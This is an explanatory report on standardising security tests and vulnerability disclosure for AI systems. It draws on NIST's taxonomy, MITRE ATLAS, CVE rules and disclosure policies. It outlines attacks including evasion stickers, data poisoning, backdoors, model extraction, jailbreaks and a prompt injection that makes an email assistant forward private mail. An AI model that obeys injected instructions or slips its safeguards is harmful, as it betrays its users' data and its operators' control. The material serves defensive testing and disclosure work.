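# Standardising security testing and vulnerability disclosure for AI systems

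## Security tests, disclosure and the range of AI systems they must cover

Security testing means attacking a product, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. In vulnerability disclosure, the finder then tells the maker about a weakness, the maker repairs it, and the public learns of it once a repair exists or an agreed time has run out. The software industry has developed shared ways of doing both since the late 1990s, and makers of artificial intelligence (AI) products have borrowed many of them. But AI products work very differently from one another. They include cameras that read road signs, programs that spot malicious files and chatbots that handle someone's correspondence, and an attack that defeats one may be irrelevant to another.

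### Models, systems and three examples

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as an image into a label or a question into an answer. An AI system is the product built around one or more models, with its data, interfaces, tools and permissions. The difference matters because the same model can be fairly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Tricking a language model on a question-and-answer website produces bad text, but if the product has access to a mailbox, the same trick can cause the owner to lose the mailbox's contents.

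The usual reference for attacks on such systems is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered AI 100-2 and last updated in March 2025. Its definition of an AI system includes the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software around it. However, it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Ordinary break-ins, such as using a stolen cloud password to copy a model off a server, are left to the rest of computer security. The taxonomy also excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

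Three systems will serve as examples throughout.

- **The road-sign classifier** sits in a car. It takes a camera image and returns one label from a fixed list of signs. An attacker who cannot touch the car can still touch the signs.
- **The malware detector** examines a file and returns a verdict, malicious or benign. Its maker retrains it regularly on newly collected files, some of which attackers wrote.
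- **The email assistant** is a language model that can read its user's inbox, summarise messages and send mail. Its input is any text at all, strangers' messages included, and its output includes actions.

In NIST's terms, the sign classifier and the malware detector are predictive AI, and the email assistant is generative AI. The taxonomy covers these two classes in separate chapters because some of the attacks differ.

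### The main families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and usually calculates which small change to the input would move the model most towards a wrong answer, makes that change, trims it to a permitted size, and repeats. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, so they have to search by trial and error, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. To evade a malware detector, the attacker must also ensure that the altered file still runs and does its damage. Researchers did this against a commercial detector from the company Cylance, using a "universal"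 evasion, which works on many inputs instead of just one.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. The taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords). The investigators examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

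Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants data in the training material to change how the model later behaves. In one incident, somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the malware classification service that learned from those samples came to misclassify the family. A backdoor is more selective. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives those images a chosen label, so the model learns to assign that label to any image with the patch while classifying other images as before. Developers of language models collect text from all over the web, which gives attackers another way to poison training data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

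Model extraction means learning a model's parameters or design from its answers. Attackers cannot extract an exact copy, according to research cited in the taxonomy, but they can aim for a substitute that performs about as well on the same task. They often use the substitute to prepare another attack. For example, researchers who wanted to get past Proofpoint's email protection system trained an imitation of its model, studied the imitation, and used what they learned against the real product.

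Another family of attacks infers information about the training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, it reveals the diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the records it trains on, so in the simplest method the attacker measures the error on the record in question and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. Language models can leak training data more directly. Given the opening words of a passage about a person, a model will sometimes complete it with a real email address or telephone number from its training text.

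A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to make it produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks make the model's instructions conflict, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training probably did not cover, such as an encoded string or a less common language. Jailbreaks do not apply to the road-sign classifier, because it has no refusals to get around.

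Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes, and the model then follows them against the intent of its user or operator. Suppose a stranger sends a message to somebody who uses the email assistant, and the text of the message tells the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant may carry out the stranger's order along the way. Vassilev and colleagues put this down to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and they compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. They also describe a self-spreading version, in which the injected text has the model send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. (The taxonomy calls all this *indirect* prompt injection. It reserves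 *direct* for instructions that the user types in to override the designer's.)

To define a test, a tester needs a threat model as well as a name from this list. A threat model is a written description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The four groups of goals are disrupting the service, making it give wrong results, extracting private information and, for generative systems, bypassing restrictions on use. Two tests of "evasion" with different threat models can differ greatly in how capable an attacker they assume.

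The 2025 edition also gives every family an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev explained that an index allows precise references to attacks and mitigations and helps industry build products that check compliance. Since June 2025, NIST has noted on the edition's publication page that there is an error on page x, which holds part of the index, and has deferred the correction to a later update.

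The other common reference is ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE draws its entries from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams (testers who set out to make a system fail as an attacker would), and models the catalogue on ATT&CK, its older one for ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS also collects case studies, including the virus-sharing incident and the Cylance evasion. It is updated more often than NIST's document. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a switch to monthly releases and, from the project phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Part of that work extended the coverage of language models and of agents (AI systems that take actions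 with little human oversight). Testers can use both references as lists of things to try, but neither specifies how many attempts a test should make or what result is good enough.

### One software bug, from test to publication

Ordinary software has a routine for all this, as the well-known Heartbleed case shows. In 2014 two parties independently found the same mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. A request that contained one byte but gave its length as 64 kilobytes got back that byte and whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

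Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, came across the bug while improving their own testing tool. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it separately.

Mehta reported the flaw to the OpenSSL team, who could repair the code, before the public knew about it. Codenomicon reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which acts as a go-between for people who find flaws and the makers of the software. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, finders tell the responsible parties first and publish after a fix or an agreed time.

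Heartbleed was assigned the identifier CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public programme run by MITRE that gives each known vulnerability a unique number. Because Heartbleed had two finders and was reported through two routes, it at one point had two numbers, and the programme withdrew the duplicate. A unique number lets an administrator in one country match a bug to the results of a scanning tool from another.

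The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a weakness from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs a password, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database gave Heartbleed 5.0 under the version of the system then in use and 7.5 under a later version, although the bug had not changed. Even in the established routine, then, the score depends a good deal on the formula.

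**Patch and publication.** On 7 April 2014 OpenSSL released version 1.0.1g, which checks the stated length of each request and discards the request if that length is false. The same day it published an advisory naming the affected versions, 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f. Everyone who ran an affected server then had to install the new version, which took longer.

Three fairly ordinary things make the routine repeatable. The software had a known version, so anyone could find out whether a given server had the bug. The same malformed request drew excess memory out of any affected server, so the finder and the OpenSSL team could both reproduce the failure. People could also check the patch by reading the few changed lines and resending the request to see that nothing leaked.

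AI systems complicate all three. A provider can replace the model behind an online assistant without changing the product's name. A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. As for the patch, Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography can often offer, and that many defences are used because they appear to work in practice. People in the field also disagree about which kinds of model misbehaviour count as a "vulnerability".

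### Who wants common tests, and three kinds of standard

Several groups would like something as dependable for AI, though for different purposes. A company choosing between two email assistants wants to compare them, but the vendors' figures are of little use if each vendor chose its own attacks. Regulators need evidence that they can demand from every firm and, if necessary, have someone else reproduce. Developers want to save money, since one accepted test is cheaper than a separate questionnaire from every customer, and to receive reports with enough detail to act on. Outside researchers want to know where to send a finding, what it should contain, and whether they risk a lawsuit or a closed account for having looked. They also want to build on one another's results, but Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in research papers on defences are routinely incomparable because the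 papers do not share assumptions and methods.

The word "standard" covers at least three kinds of document that could help these people.

A requirement standard specifies that testing must be done and who must do it. For the email assistant, it might require the provider to test for prompt injection before each release and keep the records. The provider could comply by doing anything from an afternoon's work to a month's.

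A method standard sets out how to design, run and report the test. For the same assistant, it would specify where the hostile text goes (in the body of an email, or also in attachments), whether the attackers may adapt to the product's defences, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and the definition of success. A rate of five per cent could mean that 5% of all attempts worked, or that 5% of attacked mailboxes leaked at least one message after a hundred attempts each, and these are very different levels of safety.

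A reporting format specifies what a person who finds a weakness should report: the product and version, the steps to reproduce the failure, its effect, and who else might have the same problem. It does not require anyone to test anything. It lets the recipient act on the report without asking for more information, and pass it on to other makers in a form they recognise.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and NIST describes it as a common language to inform other standards and practice guides. It is not itself a requirement, a method or a report form, but all three can cite NISTAML.015 to identify the same attack. Each would still have to specify what to do about it.

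## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Anyone writing a standard test or report form for weaknesses first has to decide which weaknesses it covers, and specialists in AI security have not agreed on that. In January 2025, the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, heard from a working group that had surveyed its members on which AI cases should get a CVE number. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the meeting notes (CVE Board, 2025). The definitions in use differ mainly over which kinds of harm count and whether there has to be an attacker.

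### Competing definitions

Software security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, integrity means nobody can alter data or behaviour without permission, and availability means the product works when its users need it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the CVE programme's then-current definition of a vulnerability as a problem in a component that results from an exploitable weakness and harms one or more of these properties.

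CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and makers coordinate disclosure, instead defines a vulnerability in terms of rules, as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy is one that everybody takes for granted, for example that one customer cannot read another's files. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), the centre's handbook, contains this definition, and so does the current web edition, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The definition does not mention an attacker, but for everyday purposes CERT/CC describes a vulnerability more narrowly, as an undesirable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise could not.

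The CVE programme has since combined the two approaches in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and bind the organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of which are software makers. Their definition of a vulnerability joins the three-property test and CERT/CC's wording with a semicolon, which leaves it unclear whether a case must meet both. But the programme lists "another violation of security policy" among its examples of a security impact, so meeting either one is probably enough.

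Cattell and colleagues think any definition of this kind misses too much in machine learning, and propose the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. Intent is what the makers say the model is for, including how well it should perform. Scope is the inputs and uses they consider valid, along with known limitations. Both would appear in an extended model card, a published document that describes a model. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model but not in another.

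*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a shared reporting system, gives "flaw" a meaning close to CERT/CC's definition, except that the policy in question may concern safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. It defines an *incident* as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas CERT/CC also counts failed attempts. The paper defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

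Transluce, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has to sort its own findings before publishing them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, divides them into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To be a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible and pass three tests:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
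- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most other findings about how models behave are behavioural flaws, such as flattery of the user, manipulation, hate speech, or harm to users' mental health. So are most weaknesses in safeguards, except the few that are severe and widely recognised as such, for instance because they concern biological or offensive cyber capabilities. The label affects how Transluce discloses a finding. It normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and, if the system is publicly available, waits no more than 60 days before publishing unless both sides agree to a longer period. For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case whether to give any advance notice, partly because public knowledge may help people choose a safer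 product.

### Whether AI vulnerabilities are a special kind

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, describes two positions. One is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, which puts them outside the threat models that security professionals are used to. The other is that only the violation of a security property matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability the vendor should fix, whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection.

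Cattell and colleagues make the most detailed case for a separate category. Their case has several premises, and the reply is stronger against some than others.

Users expect models to make some mistakes, such as a spam filter missing some junk mail. A report of one missed message gives the maker little more than an extra training example, and even thousands of misses may not change how the maker works. A report becomes useful when it describes an easy method for getting mail past the filter. A single wrong result can prove a bug in ordinary software, but here the reporter needs a method or a statistically sound error rate. This is a good reason not to count every wrong answer as a vulnerability. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) comes close to doing so when it lists incorrect predictions among the undesired effects of a vulnerability. The argument is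 much weaker for leaks. If the email assistant forwards a private message to a stranger even once, that is enough to count, however low its error rate. Cattell and colleagues themselves accept that some failures are unacceptable even once.

A language model has no clear "exploited" state, because its answers vary and can be somewhat harmful, whereas a server either leaked memory through Heartbleed or did not. The outcome can be clear when the whole system is considered. If an attack tries to make an AI system send an email, the message has either left the mailbox or not, even if the attack succeeds only one time in ten. If the alleged harm is the text itself, somebody still has to judge how bad it is.

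**There is often no faulty line of code to repair.** The maker may have to retrain the model, change its design, or redefine what it is for. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that such issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But the CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to assign numbers whether or not a fix is available, so an issue that is hard to repair can still qualify under its rules. The repair may also lie outside the model. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that only external safeguards can help because models process all prompts alike, whether an administrator or a user wrote them. That argument gives some support to both sides, because the cause is peculiar to AI but the remedy could be as ordinary as a permission check.

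Much of the harm involves no attacker. A model can treat one group worse than another without anybody breaking in. Reports of this are also hard to judge, because the reporter's sample may be biased and only the vendor may have the data to show it. Supporters of the property-based view can only reply that such problems belong to a different department. Piao and colleagues contrast AI with spell-checkers, because nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling of abusive messages. On this account, the new thing about AI is that people expect its makers to prevent more kinds of harm.

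The property-based view is convincing for leaks, hijacked accounts and outages, and the CVE Program has adopted a version of it. Its numbering authorities must not use the type of technology, AI included, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a number. The view also fits where the problems seem to arise. The programme's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Bias and harmful text need a category of their own, whatever it is called, because the three properties do not cover them.

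### Five cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The first three use the road-sign classifier and the email assistant from earlier.

1. Somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, and the classifier reads it as a speed limit.
2. A stranger's email makes the assistant forward its user's private messages.
3. A user jailbreaks the assistant, and it gives instructions that it should have refused but that anyone can find in a library.
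4. A bank's model gives members of one group lower credit scores than equally reliable borrowers from other groups. Nobody has attacked it.
5. A developer downloads a model file, and opening it runs a hidden program. This can happen because some file formats for models can contain executable instructions as well as numbers, and the software that loads the file carries them out.

The verdicts in the table apply each text as written, and the organisations concerned might decide some of them differently.

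| Case | CVE Program, three-property half | CERT/CC, security policy | Cattell and colleagues, flaw | Longpre and colleagues | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a road sign | Arguable (integrity) | Yes, if outsiders should not control what the car reads | Yes, unless the card excludes altered signs | Flaw, vulnerability | Probably a behavioural flaw, for want of a specific fix |
| Email that forwards private messages | Yes (confidentiality) | Yes | Yes, unless the card excludes prompt injection | Flaw, vulnerability | Security vulnerability, if a specific fix is feasible |
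| Jailbreak, public information only | No | Only if the provider's content rules are security policy | Yes, if the card promises a refusal | Flaw; a vulnerability only if it may lead to harm | Behavioural flaw, unless the jailbreak is universal |
| Biased credit score | No | No | Yes, if the card promises equal treatment | Flaw, hazard; an incident once it has harmed applicants | Behavioural flaw |
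| Malicious model file | Yes, in the loading software | Yes, in the loading software | Not on a literal reading | Flaw, vulnerability | Security vulnerability, if the loading software can be made safe |

It is unclear whether a sticker that makes a car's classifier misread a road sign exploits a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, physical attacks should not count as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against them. The sticker is physical, but the programme's examples of physical access concern a device's own processor, memory and other hardware, and this attacker never touches the car. Two careful numbering authorities could therefore reach different answers. The decision would be much easier if the manufacturer had claimed that the classifier copes with altered signs.

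Evasion of the malware detector raises a similar difficulty. The CVE Program excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect detection", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. An altered file that gets past a detector would usually fall under that exclusion. Earlier decisions were inconsistent. Cattell and colleagues note that the imitation attack on Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number, while the evasion of Cylance's detector received only a public note from CERT.

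The email case comes closest to agreement, but two of the verdicts on it are conditional. Cattell and colleagues let a maker state that a language model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope. That might be reasonable for a bare model, but they add that a product with access to email or a calendar must deal with the risk. Transluce's verdict depends on whether there is a fix. No known change to the model stops every injection, but the maker could require the user to confirm each message before the assistant sends it. The same finding might therefore fail Transluce's third test if described as "the model obeys hidden instructions" but would pass if described as "the product sends mail without asking".

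Most of the disagreement about the jailbreak case is over whether a provider's content rules are security policy. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because, in its view, they affect only the user's own session. CERT/CC's everyday description would probably exclude this one too, since the user gained only information available in a library. Transluce considers the method as well as the answer. Its policy counts a universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability because the same technique could be used on far more dangerous requests, so a harmless answer may only be a demonstration. A tester who kept only the answer, and not the prompt and the range of requests it worked on, could not tell which category applied.

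The definitions differ most clearly on the credit score. CERT/CC's general definition would exclude it because, although the definition does not require an attacker, it does require a security policy, and fairness to borrowers is not one. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report if the bank had promised equal treatment and the reporter's sample was sound, though they allow that a small difference might still be within industry standards.

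In the model file example, the vulnerability could be in the file or in the software that loads it. The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a file that an attacker wrote from scratch does not qualify, though a legitimate model that somebody has tampered with may. The loading software is the stronger candidate if its users reasonably expect it to read data and it runs programs instead. The draft playbook covers bugs of this kind as well as prompt injection. Taken literally, the otherwise broad flaw definition of Cattell and colleagues excludes this case, because the model has not exhibited any behaviour. They do accept reports about the surrounding infrastructure, so the exclusion is probably an accident of wording.

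### Consequences for standards

A narrow definition makes it fairly easy to write a test that two laboratories would score the same way. To test the email assistant for leaks, a tester can plant a unique secret in a mailbox, send a hostile message, and check whether the secret reaches an outside address. Nobody has to decide whether the outcome was offensive or unfair. A report form can then include fields for the property the attack violated and the steps to repeat it.

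A standard confined to the three properties would leave out a large part of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues linked vendors in their sample to about 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The database probably overstates the share, since journalists tend to cover misinformation while companies can fix security holes quietly.

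Broader definitions cover those complaints but require a written standard to test against. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose model card allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files and misses on 10% of malicious ones, measured separately for each customer with more than 100 machines. A tester can count errors against those limits, but not against a statement that the detector should be reliable. For a credit model, the bank would have to state which groups it compares, by what measure, and how large a difference it tolerates.

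The less a maker promises in a model card, the fewer of the model's failures count as flaws, so makers have a reason to write less. Cattell and colleagues contrast the long card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's model, which was meant as a base for others to build on. A maker can also list a known weakness as out of scope. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, under which a use that enough people adopt comes into scope even if the maker never intended it. Somebody would have to set that threshold, and they suggest independent adjudicators for disputed reports.

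Transluce avoids relying on the maker's documents by asking whether people widely agree that a behaviour is undesirable. This test works for a clear case such as a stolen mailbox, but for disputed behaviour the result depends on the judgement of whoever applies the policy. Another evaluator could apply the same policy and publish on a different day. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable AI behaviour.

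The CVE Program has rules for doubtful cases. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, numbering authorities should agree. If the supplier decides that it doesn't, others can dispute the decision. An authority that cannot reach a clear answer after a good-faith effort should assign a number so that people can refer to the problem while they debate it. If a consensus develops, the programme must consider changing its rules. Under the rules, an accepted practice can also become a vulnerability because of social and technical changes, as happened with protocols that send passwords and other data unencrypted.

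Organisations can exchange findings without agreeing on a definition of a vulnerability if each report records the facts the definitions depend on. For the forwarded emails, these would include which property the attack violated, what relevant promise the maker had made, what part the attacker played, and whether any real user lost data. Longpre and colleagues begin their form in roughly this way, by asking whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A security team could then pick out the reports it considers vulnerabilities, and a consumer body could use the rest.

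## Why a test written for one kind of AI system does not fit another

An attacker can change a model's input by putting a sticker on a stop sign or hiding instructions in an email, but a tester cannot use the same procedure for both attacks. For instance, the sticker test needs a limit on how much of the sign the attacker may cover, which has no equivalent in an email.

### The five parts of a test

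To describe a security test fully, a tester has to specify five things:

1. The system under test, which may be a bare model or a whole product, in a particular version and with particular settings.
2. The attacker's access, meaning what the attacker can see and touch.
3. The changes the attacker may make to an input, to the training data or to the surroundings.
4. The rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
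5. The budget, such as the number of attempts, the computing time or the hours of work.

A threat model defines much of what a test needs, but the tester still has to turn the attacker's goal into a rule that two people would apply the same way when judging whether an attack succeeded.

For image classifiers, researchers have condensed most of the list into one formula. The robust error is the share of inputs on which an attacker can get a wrong answer:

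> robust error = E over (x, y) of max over δ in Δ of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

- x is an input, such as a picture of a stop sign, and y is its correct label.
- δ is the change, an amount to add to each value in the picture. Δ is the set of all changes the attacker may make.
- f is the classifier, so f(x + δ) is the label it gives the altered picture.
- 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here it is 1 when the label is wrong.
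- "max over δ in Δ" means that the attacker makes the best available choice. A picture scores 1 if even one allowed change produces a wrong label.
- E is the expected value, the average over the inputs the classifier will meet. In practice a tester averages over a sample.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, reports robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the robust error. The robust error includes pictures that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, because leaving a picture unaltered normally counts as an allowed change. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 45 of those 90, the robust error is 55%, but the attack success rate among the 90 is 50%. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the success rate equals 1 minus robust accuracy only if the classifier makes no mistakes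 on unaltered inputs.

Croce and colleagues point out that computing the maximum exactly is generally intractable, so testers run attacks and count the successes. Attacks can miss harmful changes that exist, so the measured robust error is a lower bound on the true figure.

In the formula, f stands for the system under test, Δ for the allowed changes, and "≠ y" for the success rule. The formula leaves out access and budget because the maximum assumes a perfect search, but both matter once a tester has to run a real search.

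### Images and pixel bounds

For images, Δ often limits how far each colour value may change. A digital picture usually stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight. Croce and colleagues use this bound for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger ones. They took both bounds from earlier research, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same.

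They also rank classifiers under a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1). The two limits are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each one by the full eight steps, which the other limit allows, gives a length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit.

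A sticker completely changes a small part of the picture, but a bound of 8/255 allows only a slight change to each pixel. A good score at 8/255 is therefore poor evidence that a model can withstand stickers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model which withstands small changes spread across a picture may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

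The ranking of defences also depends on the size of the bound. Scionis and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as the bound grows, and found that the better of two classifiers at a small bound can be the worse one at a large bound. When they moved away from the usual sizes, nearly every defence changed its place in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places under the Euclidean limit, and on ImageNet all ten models shifted by at least two under the per-pixel limit.

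Even among image classifiers, the standard test does not suit every design. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that behave randomly, those that run an optimisation each time they classify a picture, and those that give an attacker no gradient (which shows what small change would alter the output most). These features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool, so a tester has to build an attack for each case.

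### Files, records and text

Adding eight to every byte of a malicious program would almost certainly stop it from running, so a test of a malware detector needs a different kind of limit.

A detector of this kind first converts a file z into a list of numbers called features, x = φ(z). One feature might record whether an app asks to use the camera. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which features to change, but there is usually no way to turn the altered list back into a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which only change the numbers, from problem-space attacks, which produce a real object. They list four constraints on a problem-space attack:

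- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered program still does what the original did. No method can decide this for every program, so testers run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
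- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

In the robust-error formula, x + δ becomes φ(T(z)), where T is a sequence of edits, and the maximum runs over the sequences that satisfy all four constraints. The edits also have side effects. A function call added to change one feature needs its own parameters and libraries, which change other features. The detector then receives x + δ + η, where η is the sum of these side effects. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance.

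Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, but the reverse does not always hold. A test that changes only the feature values can therefore report an evasion that nobody could carry out. Such a test is more useful for ruling out attacks, if its search was thorough.

The constraints do not make such attacks rare. The same team copied working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, using a collection of about 170,000 apps and full knowledge of the detector. The modified apps evaded a leading research detector and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes to make on average. The team also found that a cap on the number or size of feature changes, the nearest equivalent to 8/255, is less relevant here, because the modified app has to work and look normal but can differ from the original in many features.

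**Tables of facts about people or transactions limit the changes an attacker can make.** In the bank's credit model, an applicant cannot alter their age, the income field must hold a number in a permitted range, and the monthly payment has to agree with the loan's size, length and interest rate. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers enforce relations between columns least often, in 28 studies, and that only 13 studies covered all three kinds of limit. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that only one earlier attack on such models supported these relations.

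*TabularBench* (2024) reports that tests overestimate a model's robustness when they ignore the constraints on valid records, even though this gives the attacker more freedom. The likely reason is that an unconstrained attack produces impossible records, which fail a validity check and then count as attacks that the model withstood.

There is no agreed way to measure how much a text has been changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on the difficulty of measuring progress in this field, that image researchers needed to limit how much an attacker could change a picture because the correct label depends on the picture. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog would not show that the model had made a mistake. Jailbreak researchers almost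 always let the attacker type anything, because a jailbreak aims at output that the model should never produce, whatever the user types.

Some attempts should not count as attacks. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model's compliance reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues find no clear standard for which prompts are valid attacks. Researchers could set artificial limits, such as a fixed number of words before the request, which would make tests easier to compare and repeat but would leave out most of what real attackers do.

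### Success rules and budgets

A tester can check whether an attack on a classifier worked by comparing two labels, but a jailbreak test needs a person or another model to judge the response. Automated judges also make mistakes.

With an agent, the tester can often look for an action instead, such as a sent email. But Rando and colleagues point out that the test then needs a realistic environment, with believable messages in the mailbox and tools that respond. Building one is expensive, and each new task adds to the cost. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open project on AI security, also recommends testing single requests and long conversations separately, because an agent that resists an attack on the first turn may give in by the tenth.

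Tests differ in the unit they use to limit an attacker's effort. Scionis and colleagues count queries, meaning each forward or backward pass through the model, and their results depend on how many they allow. For one type of bound, their combination of attacks matched or beat the standard combination on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Queries are a poor measure for jailbreaks if, as Rando and colleagues report, human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does. Hours of skilled work would be a better unit, though less exact.

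The OWASP guide instead bases the budget on the expected attacker. In its example, a tester examines a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. With access only to the model's answers, the tester finds no attack that is both feasible and harmful. But the expected attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days and access to a database of horse pictures. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on those pictures and uses it to prepare altered photographs. One of them would cause unacceptable harm in the real system, so the system fails a test it would have passed with a smaller budget.

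### One model in three products

The test can change even when the model and the attack technique stay the same. Suppose a company offers one language model as a public chatbot, an assistant for hospital staff, and an agent that manages email, and a tester tries prompt injection on each. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that the harm depends on the details of the domain and the adversary. In this example, the differences might be as follows.

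| | Public chatbot | Hospital assistant | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets to protect | The operator's reputation and confidential instructions | Patient records and the accuracy of advice on treatment | The user's messages, contacts and power to send mail |
| Route for hostile text | A web page the chatbot reads | A referral letter or an uploaded document | A stranger's message |
| Success for the attacker | The chatbot reveals its instructions or insults a customer | A patient's data reaches someone with no right to it, or a dose changes | The agent sends, deletes or forwards mail without the user's consent |

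A detector that suits one product may be useless in another. In one of the OWASP examples, the tester asks for somebody's telephone number and counts any series of digits in the answer as a possible leak. This works for a chatbot that should never give out numbers. In the hospital, the same detector would flag every dose and appointment time, and it would miss a diagnosis written in words.

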